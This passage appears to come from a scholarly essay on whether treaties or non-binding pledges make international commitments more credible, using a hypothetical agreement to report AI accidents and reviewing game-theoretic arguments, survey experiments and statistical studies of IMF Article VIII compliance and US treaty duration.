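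If a breach usually does only narrow damage to a state's reputation, the state risks less of that reputation on any promise, binding or not, and the possible difference between the two is smaller. But under the theory, foreign governments sort breaches by their cause and by how much the state valued the agreement, and Downs and Jones concede that governments may not be that discerning.

Blandford builds his reply partly on this weakness. He cites the political scientist Jonathan Mercer, who argued that people tend to attribute conduct that hurts them to the other side's character, and conduct they like to circumstances. A state that breaks a security promise may therefore look dangerous in general. Blandford says that other states have responded to such breaches by forming hostile alliances, arming themselves, and withholding informal help such as military bases or votes at the United Nations.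 A clear breach also gives them an obvious occasion to act together. These losses could far outweigh the loss of a few future treaties.

Blandford accepts that arming or using force is alarming in itself, but claims that breaking a promise adds to the alarm. This is plausible, but his cases make it hard to separate the broken promise from the threatening act. He argues, for example, that Soviet violations of the Allies' wartime agreements helped to cement the Western alliance. But Western governments would have had reason to fear Soviet control of Eastern Europe even if Stalin had promised nothing.

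His argument is also hard to use in favour of treaties, because the wartime agreements included Yalta, which the State Department later called a mere statement of common purposes. If breaking Yalta did wide damage, then breaking a promise can be damaging even when the promise is not clearly binding.

### When a costless statement is informative

Even if a government would lose nothing by breaking its word, its statements can still be informative, depending on whether it would gain by lying.

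Suppose two governments each have to choose a format for their accident reports, and all that matters is that they choose the same one. The first number in each cell is Government 1's payoff, and the second is Government 2's.

| | Government 2 uses format A | Government 2 uses format B |
|---|---|---|
| Government 1 uses format A | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Government 1 uses format B | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

If Government 1 announces that it will use format A, Government 2 should believe it. If Government 1 planned to use B, it would want Government 2 to use B as well, so it would announce B, because a mismatch would leave both with nothing.

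This still works if the two governments prefer different formats. They may argue over which to adopt, but once they settle on one, neither gains by switching alone. Guzman and Meyer give the example of the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, a non-binding text under which 27 maritime authorities harmonize their inspections of ships in port. A treaty would add very little credibility to such an arrangement.

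Whether to report accidents at all is a different problem. If each government benefits from the other's reports but would rather hide its own accidents, the two face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did.

| | Government 2 reports | Government 2 hides |
|---|---|---|
| Government 1 reports | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
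| Government 1 hides | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whether honest or dishonest, Government 1 would say that it intends to report, because it gains 6 by persuading Government 2 to report. An honest government gets 6 if Government 2 reports and 0 if Government 2 hides, while a dishonest one gets 8 and 2. Government 2 therefore learns nothing from the statement.

Many people would say real cooperation falls between these cases. If each 8 in the table is changed to a 5, a government no longer gains by exploiting a partner that reports. Each government then wants to report if the other will report, and to hide if the other will hide. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Talk would seem to solve the problem, because both governments prefer that both report, and neither would then want to cheat.

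Robert Aumann explained why such a promise might not be believable in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). Suppose Government 1 distrusts Government 2 and plays safe by hiding. It will get 5 if Government 2 reports and 2 if Government 2 hides, so it still wants Government 2 to report, and it will promise to report itself. The promise again doesn't separate governments that mean it from those that don't.

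Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted in *Cheap Talk* (1996) that this objection had force, but suspected that talk would often help anyway. A government that expects its partner to believe its promise does best by keeping it, because it then gets 6 rather than 5. Their suspicion seems right for governments that already partly trust each other. With these payoffs, a government should report if it thinks its partner is more than two-thirds likely to report. A declaration that raised its estimate from 60% to 70% would lead it to report, but one that raised it from 20% to 30% would not.

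Even a small loss from breaking a promise can also make cooperation much easier in a stag hunt. If hiding an accident after promising to report it lowers a government's payoff by 1, the confidence it needs in its partner falls from two-thirds to one-third. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same loss does not change the government's best choice, because hiding gains it 2 whatever its partner does. A weak promise can therefore overcome distrust between governments that would both like to cooperate, but it will not stop a government that wants to cheat.

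Governments may not know whether they face a problem of coordination or one of cheating. Guzman and Meyer point out that states can't always observe what their partners stand to gain, and that a coordination problem today may become a cheating problem later. They see this as a reason to choose a treaty even when a pledge looks sufficient. In the accident agreement, the reporting format could safely go in a declaration, but the duty to report might need the added protection of a treaty.

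Governments that will meet again also risk their reputations when they make statements. Downs and Jones cite Anne Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2002) for the idea that reputation helps to make diplomatic statements effective. A government caught lying may find it harder to convince others later, though perhaps only on the same subject if it has separate reputations for different subjects.

### Reasons to expect more from soft pledges

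Chayes and Chayes (1993), among the scholars whose optimism Downs and his co-authors criticized, think this emphasis on cheating is mistaken. In *On Compliance*, they argue that states often fall short of their commitments without deciding to cheat. The text may be ambiguous, the government may lack the staff or money to carry it out, or conditions may have changed. They propose to manage the problem through consultation, technical and financial help, and openness about what each state is doing. They also think an agreement can succeed if overall compliance is acceptable, even if it isn't perfect.

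Chayes and Chayes wrote about treaties, but hardly any of these remedies depends on treaty form. If a ministry misses the 48-hour deadline because nobody told it which accidents counted as serious, experts meeting under a declaration could fix the problem. The remedies are much less likely to work on a ministry that knows the rule and hides the accident. Downs and Jones add that a state has some control over its own excuses. It can leave the reporting office without staff and then say it lacked the capacity to report.

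Martha Finnemore and Stephen Toope, in *Alternatives to "Legalization"* (2001), question whether a sense of obligation comes from formal legal status. They think states feel obliged by rules they regard as legitimate, and that legitimacy depends on how states made the rules and whether the rules fit what states actually do. If they are right, a widely negotiated declaration could influence conduct more than a treaty that a few powerful states drafted for everyone else. This is hard to test because governments may call a rule legitimate when they already like what it requires. A fair test would measure legitimacy before anyone knew who had complied.

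Guzman and Meyer are closer to the theory of breach costs. They think pledges and treaties both work through reputation, retaliation and reciprocity, but that pledges have a smaller effect. They treat soft law as a continuum from nearly binding texts to purely political positions. A state might lose a fair amount by breaking a precise text that looks like a treaty, and almost nothing by going back on a line in a speech.

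They also suggest that a pledge can sometimes change conduct more than a treaty would. A government that gets the legal form it wants may have to concede something in return, such as a stricter rule. Making a promise binding strengthens it if its terms stay the same, but negotiators who insist on binding form may end up with weaker terms.

Because states lose less by breaking a non-binding rule, they can also update it more easily. A state may break a rule secretly to exploit its partners, or openly to persuade them to adopt a new one. Guzman and Meyer illustrate open breach with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose non-binding guidelines had prevented civilian nuclear trade with India. In 2005 and 2006 the United States negotiated a deal with India that departed from the guidelines without first going to the group. Many members objected, but in September 2008 the group gave way. If the old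 rule had become outdated, this was a useful way around each member's veto over changes. But a smaller country would probably not have succeeded, and states that had relied on the old rule learned that it gave them little protection.

### What the evidence would have to show

These positions lead to different predictions about the two drafts of the accident agreement. Some of these scholars wrote only about treaties, so parts of the table extend their reasoning to pledges.

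| Position | Effect of changing "intends to" into "shall" | When states should keep the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Mearsheimer | Almost none | When keeping it suits their power and interests |
| Downs and colleagues | None, unless partners punish breaches more | When it asks little, or punishment is severe |
| Goldsmith and Posner | Little, unless a legislature also votes | When they fear retaliation, lost reputation or failed coordination |
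| Chayes and Chayes | Small | When the rule is clear and they have the means to comply |
| Finnemore and Toope | Small, unless it makes the rule more legitimate | When they accept how the rule came about |
| Guzman and Meyer | More compliance where temptation is moderate | When the breach cost exceeds the temptation |

To tell these positions apart, researchers would need to look at promises that became inconvenient after states made them. If states abandoned treaties as readily as pledges of similar depth and with similar monitoring, the sceptics would be right about legal form. If the treaties lasted longer, researchers would also need to check whether a legislature had approved them, because Goldsmith and Posner could attribute the difference to the vote rather than to legal form.

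Settling the dispute over reputation requires evidence about what partners did after a breach. Downs and Jones expect partners to become more cautious about similar promises but to carry on as before elsewhere. Blandford expects a breach of a security promise to provoke a wider reaction, and a stronger one than the same military act would have provoked if the state had never promised to refrain from it.

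## Survey experiments on how people react to broken commitments

If voters punish a leader more for breaking a treaty than for breaking a pledge, using a treaty raises the penalty for breach, as Guzman assumed. Governments rarely make the same promise in both forms, but survey researchers can write both versions themselves. They could show some people a story in which the president hides an AI accident after signing a treaty to report such accidents, and others the same story with "treaty" changed to "declaration". If researchers assign the versions at random, a difference in disapproval too large to be due to chance should come from the changed word.

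In most experiments so far, one group reads that a policy breaks international law, and the other reads nothing about law. This measures the effect of a legal commitment compared with no commitment, so it can't show what a government gives up by choosing a pledge instead of a treaty.

### Binding force, precision and enforcement

Wallace (2013) did vary binding force in *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture*, using an experiment in two national surveys of Americans. Wallace chose torture as a tough test because people often put national security first when judging it. Legal commitments changed support for torture, and changed it most when the pressure to use torture was strongest.

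Wallace also varied three features of the agreement separately: how strongly it obliged the United States, how precise its rules were, and how far it left enforcement to third parties. The strength of the obligation seemed to make little difference to people's answers, but precision and third-party enforcement mattered much more.

If the same holds for other subjects, Americans would react about equally to a president who broke either draft of the accident agreement, because the two are equally precise and neither provides for outside enforcement. Wallace's result fits Lipson's point that vague promises are easy to escape, but it suggests that a precise pledge would be harder to escape. The result also makes the bargain described by Guzman and Meyer, in which negotiators accept weaker terms to get a binding text, look worse. If the weaker terms are also vaguer, negotiators give up precision,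 which voters respond to, for binding status, which voters mostly ignore.

A treaty could still be easier to enforce, since a court can normally rule only on legal obligations. But Guzman's survey found that most treaties don't require the parties to take disputes to a third party.

Torture may be an unusual case, however. People who think it is wrong have a reason to object whether or not the agreement forbidding it is binding. The main objection to missing a 48-hour deadline is that the government promised to meet it, so whether the promise was binding might matter more. Wallace also found that respondents' political ideology strongly affected their reactions, in directions that depended on the agreement's design. A small average effect could therefore hide larger effects that cancel out across ideological groups.

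People seem to care about legal form when choosing an agreement. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019), in *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, surveyed 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States in November and December 2016. Each respondent chose five times between two invented climate agreements. The survey randomized each agreement's features, including the cost to households, the number of participating countries, and whether the agreement was informal, legal without sanctions, or legal with sanctions. Respondents in both countries liked an agreement less when its legal status and enforcement were weaker, and Chinese respondents tended to give legal status more weight.

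This is compatible with Wallace. A voter may want a binding climate agreement because it might restrain other countries, and still not care much whether it was binding when their own president breaks it. A foreign partner needs to know how the voter reacts to the president, not which kind of agreement the voter prefers.

### How much a voluntary pledge changes opinion

If voters pay little attention to whether a commitment is legally binding, a non-binding pledge should influence them too. Tingley and Tomz tested this in *International commitments and domestic opinion* (2019) using the Paris Agreement, a treaty under which each country sets its own emissions target but is not legally bound to meet it. For their first experiment, they surveyed 2,230 American adults in November and December 2018, using quotas to approximate the population by gender, age, race or ethnicity, and region.

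Some respondents read that in 2021 the United States had joined the agreement and pledged to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 25% within ten years. The others read that it had refused to join or pledge anything. Everyone then chose between pairs of policies, some of which would honour the pledge and some break it.

When the choice was between doing nothing and a 25% cut that would cost a household $32 a month, a pledge raised support for the cut from 64% to 78%. The pledge had a larger effect when the alternative was a 10% cut for $10 a month, raising support for the 25% cut from 36% to 65%. Given the size of the groups, the margin of error on both effects is roughly 4 percentage points. In the choice between the 25% cut and doing nothing, the pledge raised support for the cut by 19 points among Republicans, 12 among independents and 10 among Democrats.

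These are large effects for a promise with no penalties attached. In a follow-up with 1,574 people, Tingley and Tomz changed the price of the 25% cut and kept the 10% cut at $10. Combined with the first experiment, it gave these results:

| Monthly cost of the 25% cut | Prefer it to the 10% cut, no pledge | Prefer it to the 10% cut, after a pledge |
|---|---|---|
| $16 | 53% | 77% |
| $32 | 36% | 65% |
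| $64 | 27% | 63% |
| $128 | 19% | 45% |

The pledge raised support at every price, but it turned a minority into a majority only at $32 and $64. At $16, most people wanted the larger cut even without a pledge, and at $128, most rejected it even after one. This pattern is similar to the earlier calculation of breach costs, where legal form mattered only when the temptation to breach was moderate.

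The size of the pledged cut also mattered. In a third experiment, 1,248 people compared a policy that would cut emissions by 25% with one that would cut them by 10%. Of those who read about no pledge, 36% preferred the 25% cut, compared with 28% of those who read that the government had pledged a cut of only 10%. The share was 65% after a pledge of 25% and 57% after a pledge of 30%, which both policies would have broken. People seem to have judged the policies against the number the government had promised. A vague pledge would give them no such number, which may partly explain why precision mattered in Wallace's surveys.

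Tingley and Tomz also told a random subset of their first sample that the agreement was voluntary, but this made no difference. They suggest that people may have felt a moral duty to keep the promise, expected serious consequences even though the agreement named none, or assumed the agreement was voluntary even without being told. In that last case, both groups believed the same thing, so the comparison can't show whether legal form matters.

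The design may also overstate the effect of a pledge alone. The comparison group read about a government that had publicly refused to promise anything, and some may have taken the refusal as a hint that cutting emissions was a bad idea. Beside each policy, the pledge group saw a reminder of whether it would honour or violate the pledge, which voters seldom get in real life. The pledge also came with membership of a treaty, which may have produced some of the effect.

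Tingley and Tomz measured which policy people preferred, not how they would treat a president who chose a different policy. A voter who thinks the government should have kept its pledge may still vote for that government.

### When other countries fall short

A state that breaks a promise may also lose its partners' cooperation, particularly if voters in the partner countries no longer see why they should keep paying. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer tested this by showing most of their respondents real figures on coal consumption before asking them to choose between agreements. Some saw only their own country's figures, while others also saw figures for another country or a group of countries.

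The figures had modest effects. Support for the most popular agreement fell by 12 percentage points among people who learned that the United Kingdom was burning more coal, but it stayed above 75%. Chinese respondents barely reacted to what other countries did. Americans who saw that China's coal use had risen became more favourable to agreements with a formal legal basis. But so did Americans who saw only their own country's figures, so China's conduct may not explain the change.

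Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer consider this encouraging for the Paris approach, because one country's failure need not weaken public support elsewhere. But it also counts against the credibility of pledges, because a government has less to lose by breaking its pledge if voters in partner countries continue their support anyway.

But their test is weaker than the title suggests. The coal figures showed how much countries had burned, but not whether they had broken a promise. Cutting coal use also makes local air cleaner, as Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer acknowledge, so people may favour it whatever other countries do. Most Chinese respondents also wrongly said that their own country's coal use had not increased, although excluding everyone who failed such checks did not substantively change the results.

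By contrast, Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, found that people support costly climate policies more when other countries adopt them too. If that is right, a government that breaks its pledge risks weakening its partners' efforts.

### Why people object to a breach

When people disapprove of a leader who breaks an agreement, they may dislike the broken promise or the new policy. In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2012) tried to separate these reactions. In May and June 2012, Chaudoin recruited about 3,500 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. They read about a fictional American company losing business to cheaper metal brackets from Europe, and a president who responded by restricting imports.

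Some respondents also read that the restrictions violated free trade agreements and that Europe would sue at the World Trade Organization. A second group read that the restrictions would destroy construction jobs, and a third read that the costs outweighed the benefits, without being given reasons. A fourth group read no argument against the restrictions.

Approval of the president's decision was 68.8% among people who read no opposing argument and 58.0% among those who read about the trade agreements, a statistically clear drop of 10.8 points (p < 0.01). Neither the argument about jobs nor the empty one had a statistically clear effect. But approval was 64.5% among people who read the empty argument, so part of the 10.8-point drop may have come from reading any objection at all.

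Later in the survey, Chaudoin asked whether the government should encourage or discourage trade. Among people with no opinion on this, the argument about trade agreements lowered approval by 14.0 points, from 73.5% to 59.5%. It lowered approval by only 5.2 points among supporters of trade and 6.3 points among opponents, and chance could easily explain either drop. Chaudoin concludes that breaking an agreement lowers approval only among people who have no view on the policy.

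The figures don't support such a firm conclusion. Even the 14.0-point drop just misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.059). It also isn't clearly larger than the 7.6-point drop that the empty argument produced in the same group, or than the 5.2-point drop among supporters of trade. The difference between the 14.0-point and 5.2-point drops is slightly smaller than its standard error, as estimated from the reported p-values.

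A follow-up in July 2012 is more persuasive because Chaudoin randomly chose whose views to influence, instead of only asking people what they thought. Half the respondents first answered questions that linked trade to job losses. Among them, the argument about trade agreements lowered approval by 2.4 points, compared with about 10 points among everyone else. A president under pressure could similarly make a breach less unpopular by talking about the jobs it would save.

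Most voters probably have no settled view on reporting AI accidents, so news of a breach might sway them fairly easily. The companies that had the accidents would have a view, and a president may worry more about losing their support than about losing voters'.

Another follow-up, with about 500 respondents, comes closer to testing whether people object to illegality in particular. Three groups read that the import restrictions would violate free trade agreements. One group also read that the United States would be going back on its word, another that Europe would retaliate, and the third that the World Trade Organization's court would rule that the restrictions broke international law. Each version lowered approval by 10 to 12 points. A government can also go back on its word or provoke retaliation by breaking a non-binding pledge. Only the court ruling depends on a treaty, and it did not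 clearly lower approval more than the other two reasons.

However, the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference. With about 125 people reading each version, the survey had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 17 points or more. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between a treaty and a pledge would require about 1,500 people in each group.

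Voters can also punish a leader for breaking a commitment that had no legal form. Chaudoin describes two experiments, by Michael Tomz in 2007 and by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in 2012, in which an American president threatened to use force against an invader and then did nothing. People were more likely to disapprove than when the president had stayed out from the start, by about 16% in Tomz's experiment and about 22% in the other. Chaudoin points out that some people may have disliked the threat itself, not the failure to carry it out. In a 2008 experiment by Tomz, people were 17% more likely to oppose an embargo on Burma after reading that it violated international law, but the embargo and the threats are too different to compare the results directly.

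Some evidence from outside the United States suggests that legal duty itself affects public opinion. Japanese respondents became more willing to end whaling after reading that it violated an international agreement and that Japan's constitution requires the country to observe its treaties. Reading that the practice was rare in similar countries had no clear effect. This experiment compared law with common practice, though, not with a pledge, which is also more than common practice. In some other countries, however, people have become more supportive of their government or its policy after learning that it broke international law.

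These experiments make breaches unusually easy to recognize, because the researchers tell people what the law is and that the government has broken it. Even so, a third of the people who read Chaudoin's argument about trade agreements could not pick it out of a list at the end of a survey that took about ten minutes. A real government might deny that an accident was serious enough to report, or that its promise was binding. A registered treaty could help in a way the experiments don't measure, because it makes a firm promise harder to deny. But if a government successfully hides an accident, voters cannot punish it for breaking either a treaty or a non-binding commitment.

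### What foreign observers expect

The risk of a domestic backlash for breaking a promise makes the promise more credible only if foreign governments expect that backlash. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced a blockade on television, which should have made backing down politically damaging. But *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) cites historians' evidence suggesting that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not seriously consider American domestic politics.

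Takei and colleagues surveyed 1,404 Americans in October 2025 to find out what ordinary people in a threatened country expect. Respondents read about a foreign leader who objected to a US military base in a neighbouring country. In one version the leader threatened to remove the base by force, and in the other made no threat. In both, the United States kept the base and the leader did nothing.

When the leader had made an empty threat, respondents were 28.6 percentage points less likely to think that the leader's own people approved (p < 0.0005). The drop was 27.1 points for democracies and 30.0 for dictatorships, not a statistically significant difference. Before respondents learned how the dispute ended, the threat had also raised, by 21.8 points for democracies and 23.7 for dictatorships, the share who expected an attack.

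So foreigners can expect a leader to be punished for breaking a public commitment that has no legal force. But they may have believed the threat for another reason, since a threat also shows that the leader is thinking about using force. The experiment had no treaty version, so it doesn't rule out that foreigners would expect a harsher punishment for breaking a treaty.

Sunk costs may be less convincing to foreigners. Takei and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Kai Quek in which determined participants were more willing to incur an extra cost, but this did not make their threats more credible to the recipients. If governments see ratification in the same way, a president could spend a year winning over the Senate and still fail to reassure a foreign partner, which would be a serious problem for Martin's theory.

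Breaking a political promise can also damage a state's credibility abroad. Americans who read about a future Chinese military build-up trusted China's later commitments less if they also read that it went against Beijing's earlier commitment to a "peaceful rise", a slogan rather than a treaty. But they were not clearly less willing to work with the Chinese government, which fits Downs and Jones's view that the damage from a breach is usually limited. The corresponding information about Japan, an American ally, harmed Japan's credibility less.

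Officials usually decide whether to rely on a foreign promise, but Takei and colleagues surveyed the public, partly because experiments on officials tend to have few participants and can miss small effects. They also cite a 2021 study by Joshua Kertzer and others of what makes a country seem determined in a dispute. Its results from the American public largely held among foreign-policy decision-makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. This is somewhat reassuring, but the study was about resolve rather than legal form. Officials can ask their lawyers whether a text is binding, so they may notice a difference that voters overlook.

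Leaders may also pay less attention to signals than the theories assume. Takei and colleagues cite Keren Yarhi-Milo's 2014 research, which found that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on their adversaries' signals. A leader who already thinks a rival hides its accidents might not believe either draft.

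## What statistical studies show about treaties and compliance

Survey experiments use fictional breaches. Studies of real governments avoid that problem, but governments choose which treaties to join. If only governments that already planned to report their AI accidents join a treaty requiring such reports, members will report more accidents than non-members even if the treaty changes nobody's behaviour.

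The classic dispute about this problem concerns a rule on foreign payments. Members that accept Article VIII of the treaty that set up the International Monetary Fund (IMF) must let people pay foreign bills, such as those for imports or interest, without restriction. Acceptance is voluntary, and many members waited decades after joining, but it is binding and permanent. The Fund offers no direct reward for accepting and rarely punishes violations. Some members have made this legal promise and others haven't, and the Fund publishes data on which members restrict payments.

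### Did accepting the rule change anything?

*International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) covers up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the rule against restricting payments restricted them in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations (26%), while other countries restricted them in 1,326 of 1,746 (76%).

Some of this gap must come from economic differences, because countries short of foreign currency have more reason to restrict payments and less reason to promise not to. Simmons therefore used a regression to compare countries with similar growth, reserves, trade conditions and time since their last restrictions. One year after its last restrictions, a country had an 87% chance of restricting payments again if it had not accepted the rule, and a 69% chance if it had. This gap of 18 percentage points grew to 27 after two years, then shrank to about 2 after five,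 when few countries of either kind went back to restrictions.

Simmons argued that governments comply to protect their reputations, because investors and traders can take their business elsewhere if a government breaks a clear legal promise. Some of the results fit this explanation. Among countries that had accepted the rule, those with a strong domestic reputation for the rule of law were 45 points less likely to break it than those with a weak one. Democracy made little difference. Governments also broke the rule more often when their neighbours did, perhaps because investors can't easily punish a whole region. Pressure from the Fund doesn't seem to explain compliance, because countries borrowing from it broke the rule more often.

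These results are only indirect evidence that breaking a treaty damages a state's reputation, because Simmons measured who broke the rule but not what they lost by it. A government that respects courts at home may respect treaties out of habit. Neighbours may break a rule together because the same crisis hit them all, although Simmons controlled for several economic shocks. The Dominican Republic had accepted the rule and still restricted payments in all 31 years of the data. Any harm this did to its reputation was not enough to change its policy.

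### Countries that changed before they signed

Simmons acknowledged in a footnote that the regression did not model how countries came to accept the rule. Von Stein (2005) started from this omission and reanalysed the same data in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*

The Fund usually encouraged a country to lift its restrictions before accepting Article VIII, so much of the change came before the legal promise. Von Stein found that, among countries that eventually accepted, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before acceptance. After adjusting for economic conditions, there was no difference in behavior between countries in those four years and those already bound.

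A regression can adjust for growth or reserves, but it can't adjust for something nobody has measured, such as a finance minister's determination to open the economy. Von Stein tried to deal with this by estimating three equations together:

- whether a country accepts the rule
- whether a country that has accepted it restricts payments
- whether a country that has not accepted it restricts payments

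Each equation has an error term for everything the data leave out. If determined ministers both accept the rule and avoid restrictions, countries with unexpectedly high chances of accepting should also have unexpectedly low chances of restricting. The errors in the first two equations should then be negatively correlated, and the treaty's estimated effect in an ordinary regression would wrongly include the effect of the ministers' determination.

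Von Stein estimated this correlation at −0.53, which was very unlikely to be due to chance. After allowing for it, von Stein found that accepting the rule lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without them, and by almost nothing after that. By this estimate, selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect that an ordinary regression found. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mostly screens countries, because accepting it takes enough effort to deter those that would not comply.

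The correlation for countries that stayed out was weaker (−0.34) and could have been due to chance. Von Stein suggested that the Fund was better at keeping out countries that would break the rule than at persuading all the others to accept it. If so, investors could learn more from a country's decision to accept the rule than from its decision to stay out.

The evidence that screening happens is stronger than the evidence for how it works. As Martin points out, von Stein says little about what made entry burdensome, or why it was more burdensome for the countries that would not comply. The Fund may simply have checked which countries were ready. In that case, the screening depended on the Fund's checks, and a treaty that anyone can sign would not screen in the same way.

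### The reply, and what survived it

In their reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may accept a rule sincerely and then face a crisis it did not foresee. Because it has staked its reputation, it will try harder than an uncommitted government to avoid restrictions. So evidence of screening is not evidence that the treaty fails to constrain.

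They also argued that countries may have lifted their restrictions early because they planned to accept the rule, which would make the early change an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had anticipated this argument and found it unlikely, for four reasons. If the prospect of a legal promise encouraged countries to open up, the Fund would probably have pressed for the promise early, but it generally waited until they had lifted most of their restrictions. Countries restricted payments more in later years than in the year they accepted, which would be a strange choice if they were trying to protect a reputation. Even more than four years before accepting, countries that eventually accepted restricted payments less than countries that never accepted. And after allowing for selection, von Stein found that the treaty did little to constrain countries. Still, these reasons don't show what the countries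 would have done if there had been no Article VIII to accept.

The more damaging objection was that Von Stein's first equation included a variable that equalled 1 in every year after a country accepted the rule. Only countries that had accepted ever had a 1, so that value guaranteed the outcome the equation was supposed to predict. Models of this kind have no correct solution under those conditions, even if software reports one.

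Simmons and Hopkins then asked how much of the disagreement came from selection, since von Stein had also changed the type of regression and the way it handled time. They ran von Stein's model twice, once assuming that unmeasured factors did not matter and once allowing for them. The numbers are the percentage points by which the rule lowered the chance of restrictions.

| Years since last restrictions | Ignoring unmeasured factors | Allowing for unmeasured factors |
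|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 16.4 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Allowing for unmeasured factors lowered the estimates by only about 4 points in the first two rows, so most of the difference between von Stein's and Simmons's results came from other modelling choices. This weakens von Stein's argument, but it doesn't much help Simmons either, because the original 27 points also depended on such choices.

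For their own estimate, Simmons and Hopkins used matching, which pairs each country that accepted the rule with a similar one that did not. They looked at 66 countries for six years each, from four years before acceptance to one year after. Paired countries had restricted payments equally often in the first four years. They were also similar in many other ways, including openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system, both of which Simmons and Hopkins treated as signs of political will. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 countries, depending on how they filled in missing data.

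Accepting the rule lowered the chance of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the same year (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 35.6) and by 24.2 points in the following year (3.9 to 43.1). Acceptance therefore probably had an effect in the second year, but that effect could have been very small or very large.

The estimate for the year of acceptance is hard to interpret even apart from its wide interval. The Fund generally did not let a country accept the rule while it still restricted payments, so countries had to lift their restrictions first. An organization could impose that condition of entry without asking for a binding promise, so the following year is a better test of the promise itself.

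The matched countries also differ from the ones that made von Stein suspicious. In the first set of matches, 66% of the countries that accepted the rule still restricted payments the year before, down only slightly from 70% three years earlier. The estimates are therefore weak evidence about countries that had already opened up when they accepted.

Matching also can't remove differences that nobody measured. Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* with a study of telephone calls urging people in New Haven, Connecticut, to vote. One researcher used matching to correct for flaws in the experiment and estimated that the calls raised turnout by five points. The original experimenters then applied the same matching to people on the call list who were never called. Their turnout still differed from the comparison group's by 5.6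 points, which the calls could not have caused.

Braumoeller and colleagues reanalysed the Article VIII data. Like von Stein's model, theirs allows for unmeasured factors, but it makes weaker assumptions about how those factors are distributed. They found both screening and constraint. The constraint was smaller than Simmons had originally estimated, but it lasted much longer.

The most reasonable reading of the dispute seems to be that accepting the rule did restrain some governments, though the size of the effect is uncertain, and that much of the difference in behaviour existed before anyone was bound. The restraint may also depend on who is in power. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009) found that a shift in a country's government to the left or right affected how likely it was to comply with Article VIII. This matters to a partner hoping that an AI agreement will outlast the next election.

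However, even a perfect estimate would not show what a state loses by choosing a pledge instead of a treaty. The countries that had not accepted Article VIII had not pledged to follow it either, so the comparison is again between a legal promise and no promise. Simmons argued that a treaty obligation invites closer scrutiny than an announcement of policy, but the data contain no group of countries that only made announcements.

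### When both versions are binding

The United States can make much the same promise in two forms. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compares treaties that went through the Senate with executive agreements. Both bind the United States equally under international law, so any difference between them must come from something else, such as the effort of winning the Senate's consent.

Nyarko collected 7,966 agreements from 1982 to 2012 that the State Department had listed as in force. Only 5% were Senate treaties. Nyarko counted an agreement as over when it disappeared from the department's list, and 20% had disappeared by the end of the study. Nyarko estimated how the form of an agreement affected its yearly risk of ending, controlling for its subject, the partner country, the president who signed it and the president's strength in the Senate.

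The Senate treaties lasted longer than the executive agreements. For a typical agreement, the chance of ending during the period studied was about 15% for a Senate treaty and 50% for an executive agreement. This counts against Oona Hathaway's argument that Senate treaties are less reliable. She reasons that Senate treaties often need further legislation before they take effect at home, and that a president can leave them more easily without Congress.

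The large gap of 35 points is for a "typical" agreement, which here means a defence agreement with Mexico signed under Ronald Reagan. Only 1% of defence agreements in the data were Senate treaties, so the estimate of how long such a treaty would last is based largely on treaties on other subjects.

Duration is also different from compliance. Nyarko reasonably chose to measure duration because compliance is hard to define and harder to compare across subjects. But a state can ignore an agreement for decades without leaving it, and an agreement can end because it has done its job. The START I nuclear treaty expired in December 2009, and Nyarko's method counts that the same way as a president's withdrawal. If negotiators tend to use executive agreements for short projects and Senate treaties for permanent arrangements, the treaties will last longer regardless of how committed the parties are.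 Controlling for subject helps, but two defence agreements may still have very different purposes.

Nyarko also tested whether treaties last longer than executive agreements because of the effort needed to get them through the Senate. If so, treaties should be especially durable when the president had weak Senate support and had to work harder for approval. The estimates point slightly in that direction. The yearly risk of ending was about 73% lower for treaties than for executive agreements when the president's support was weak, and about 69% lower when it was strong. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary because the president's party usually held between 45 and 55 seats and every treaty needed votes from the other party.

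### Which agreements presidents send to the Senate

Martin theorized that presidents take an agreement to the Senate when it is valuable enough to justify the effort of showing that they intend to keep it. Nyarko reports that Martin tested this on 4,953 agreements from 1980 to 1999. No one can observe an agreement's value directly, so Martin used three stand-ins: whether the agreement had more than two parties, the partner country's wealth per person, and the size of its economy. These predicted the use of Senate treaties, while the number of seats the president's party held did not.

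Other researchers have drawn different conclusions from similar records. Lawrence Margolis, who studied agreements from 1943 to 1977, thought presidents avoided the Senate when they lacked support there. Hathaway studied 3,119 agreements from 1980 to 2000 and attributed the choice mostly to habit, with some subjects still handled by treaty for historical reasons that no longer apply.

Nyarko's figures cause difficulties for each of these accounts. Here is how often agreements on some subjects, or of some types, took the form of Senate treaties:

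| Agreements | Share that were Senate treaties |
|---|---|
| Extradition | 94% |
| With more than two parties | 20% |
| Human rights | 17% |
| All agreements | 5% |
| Defence | 1% |

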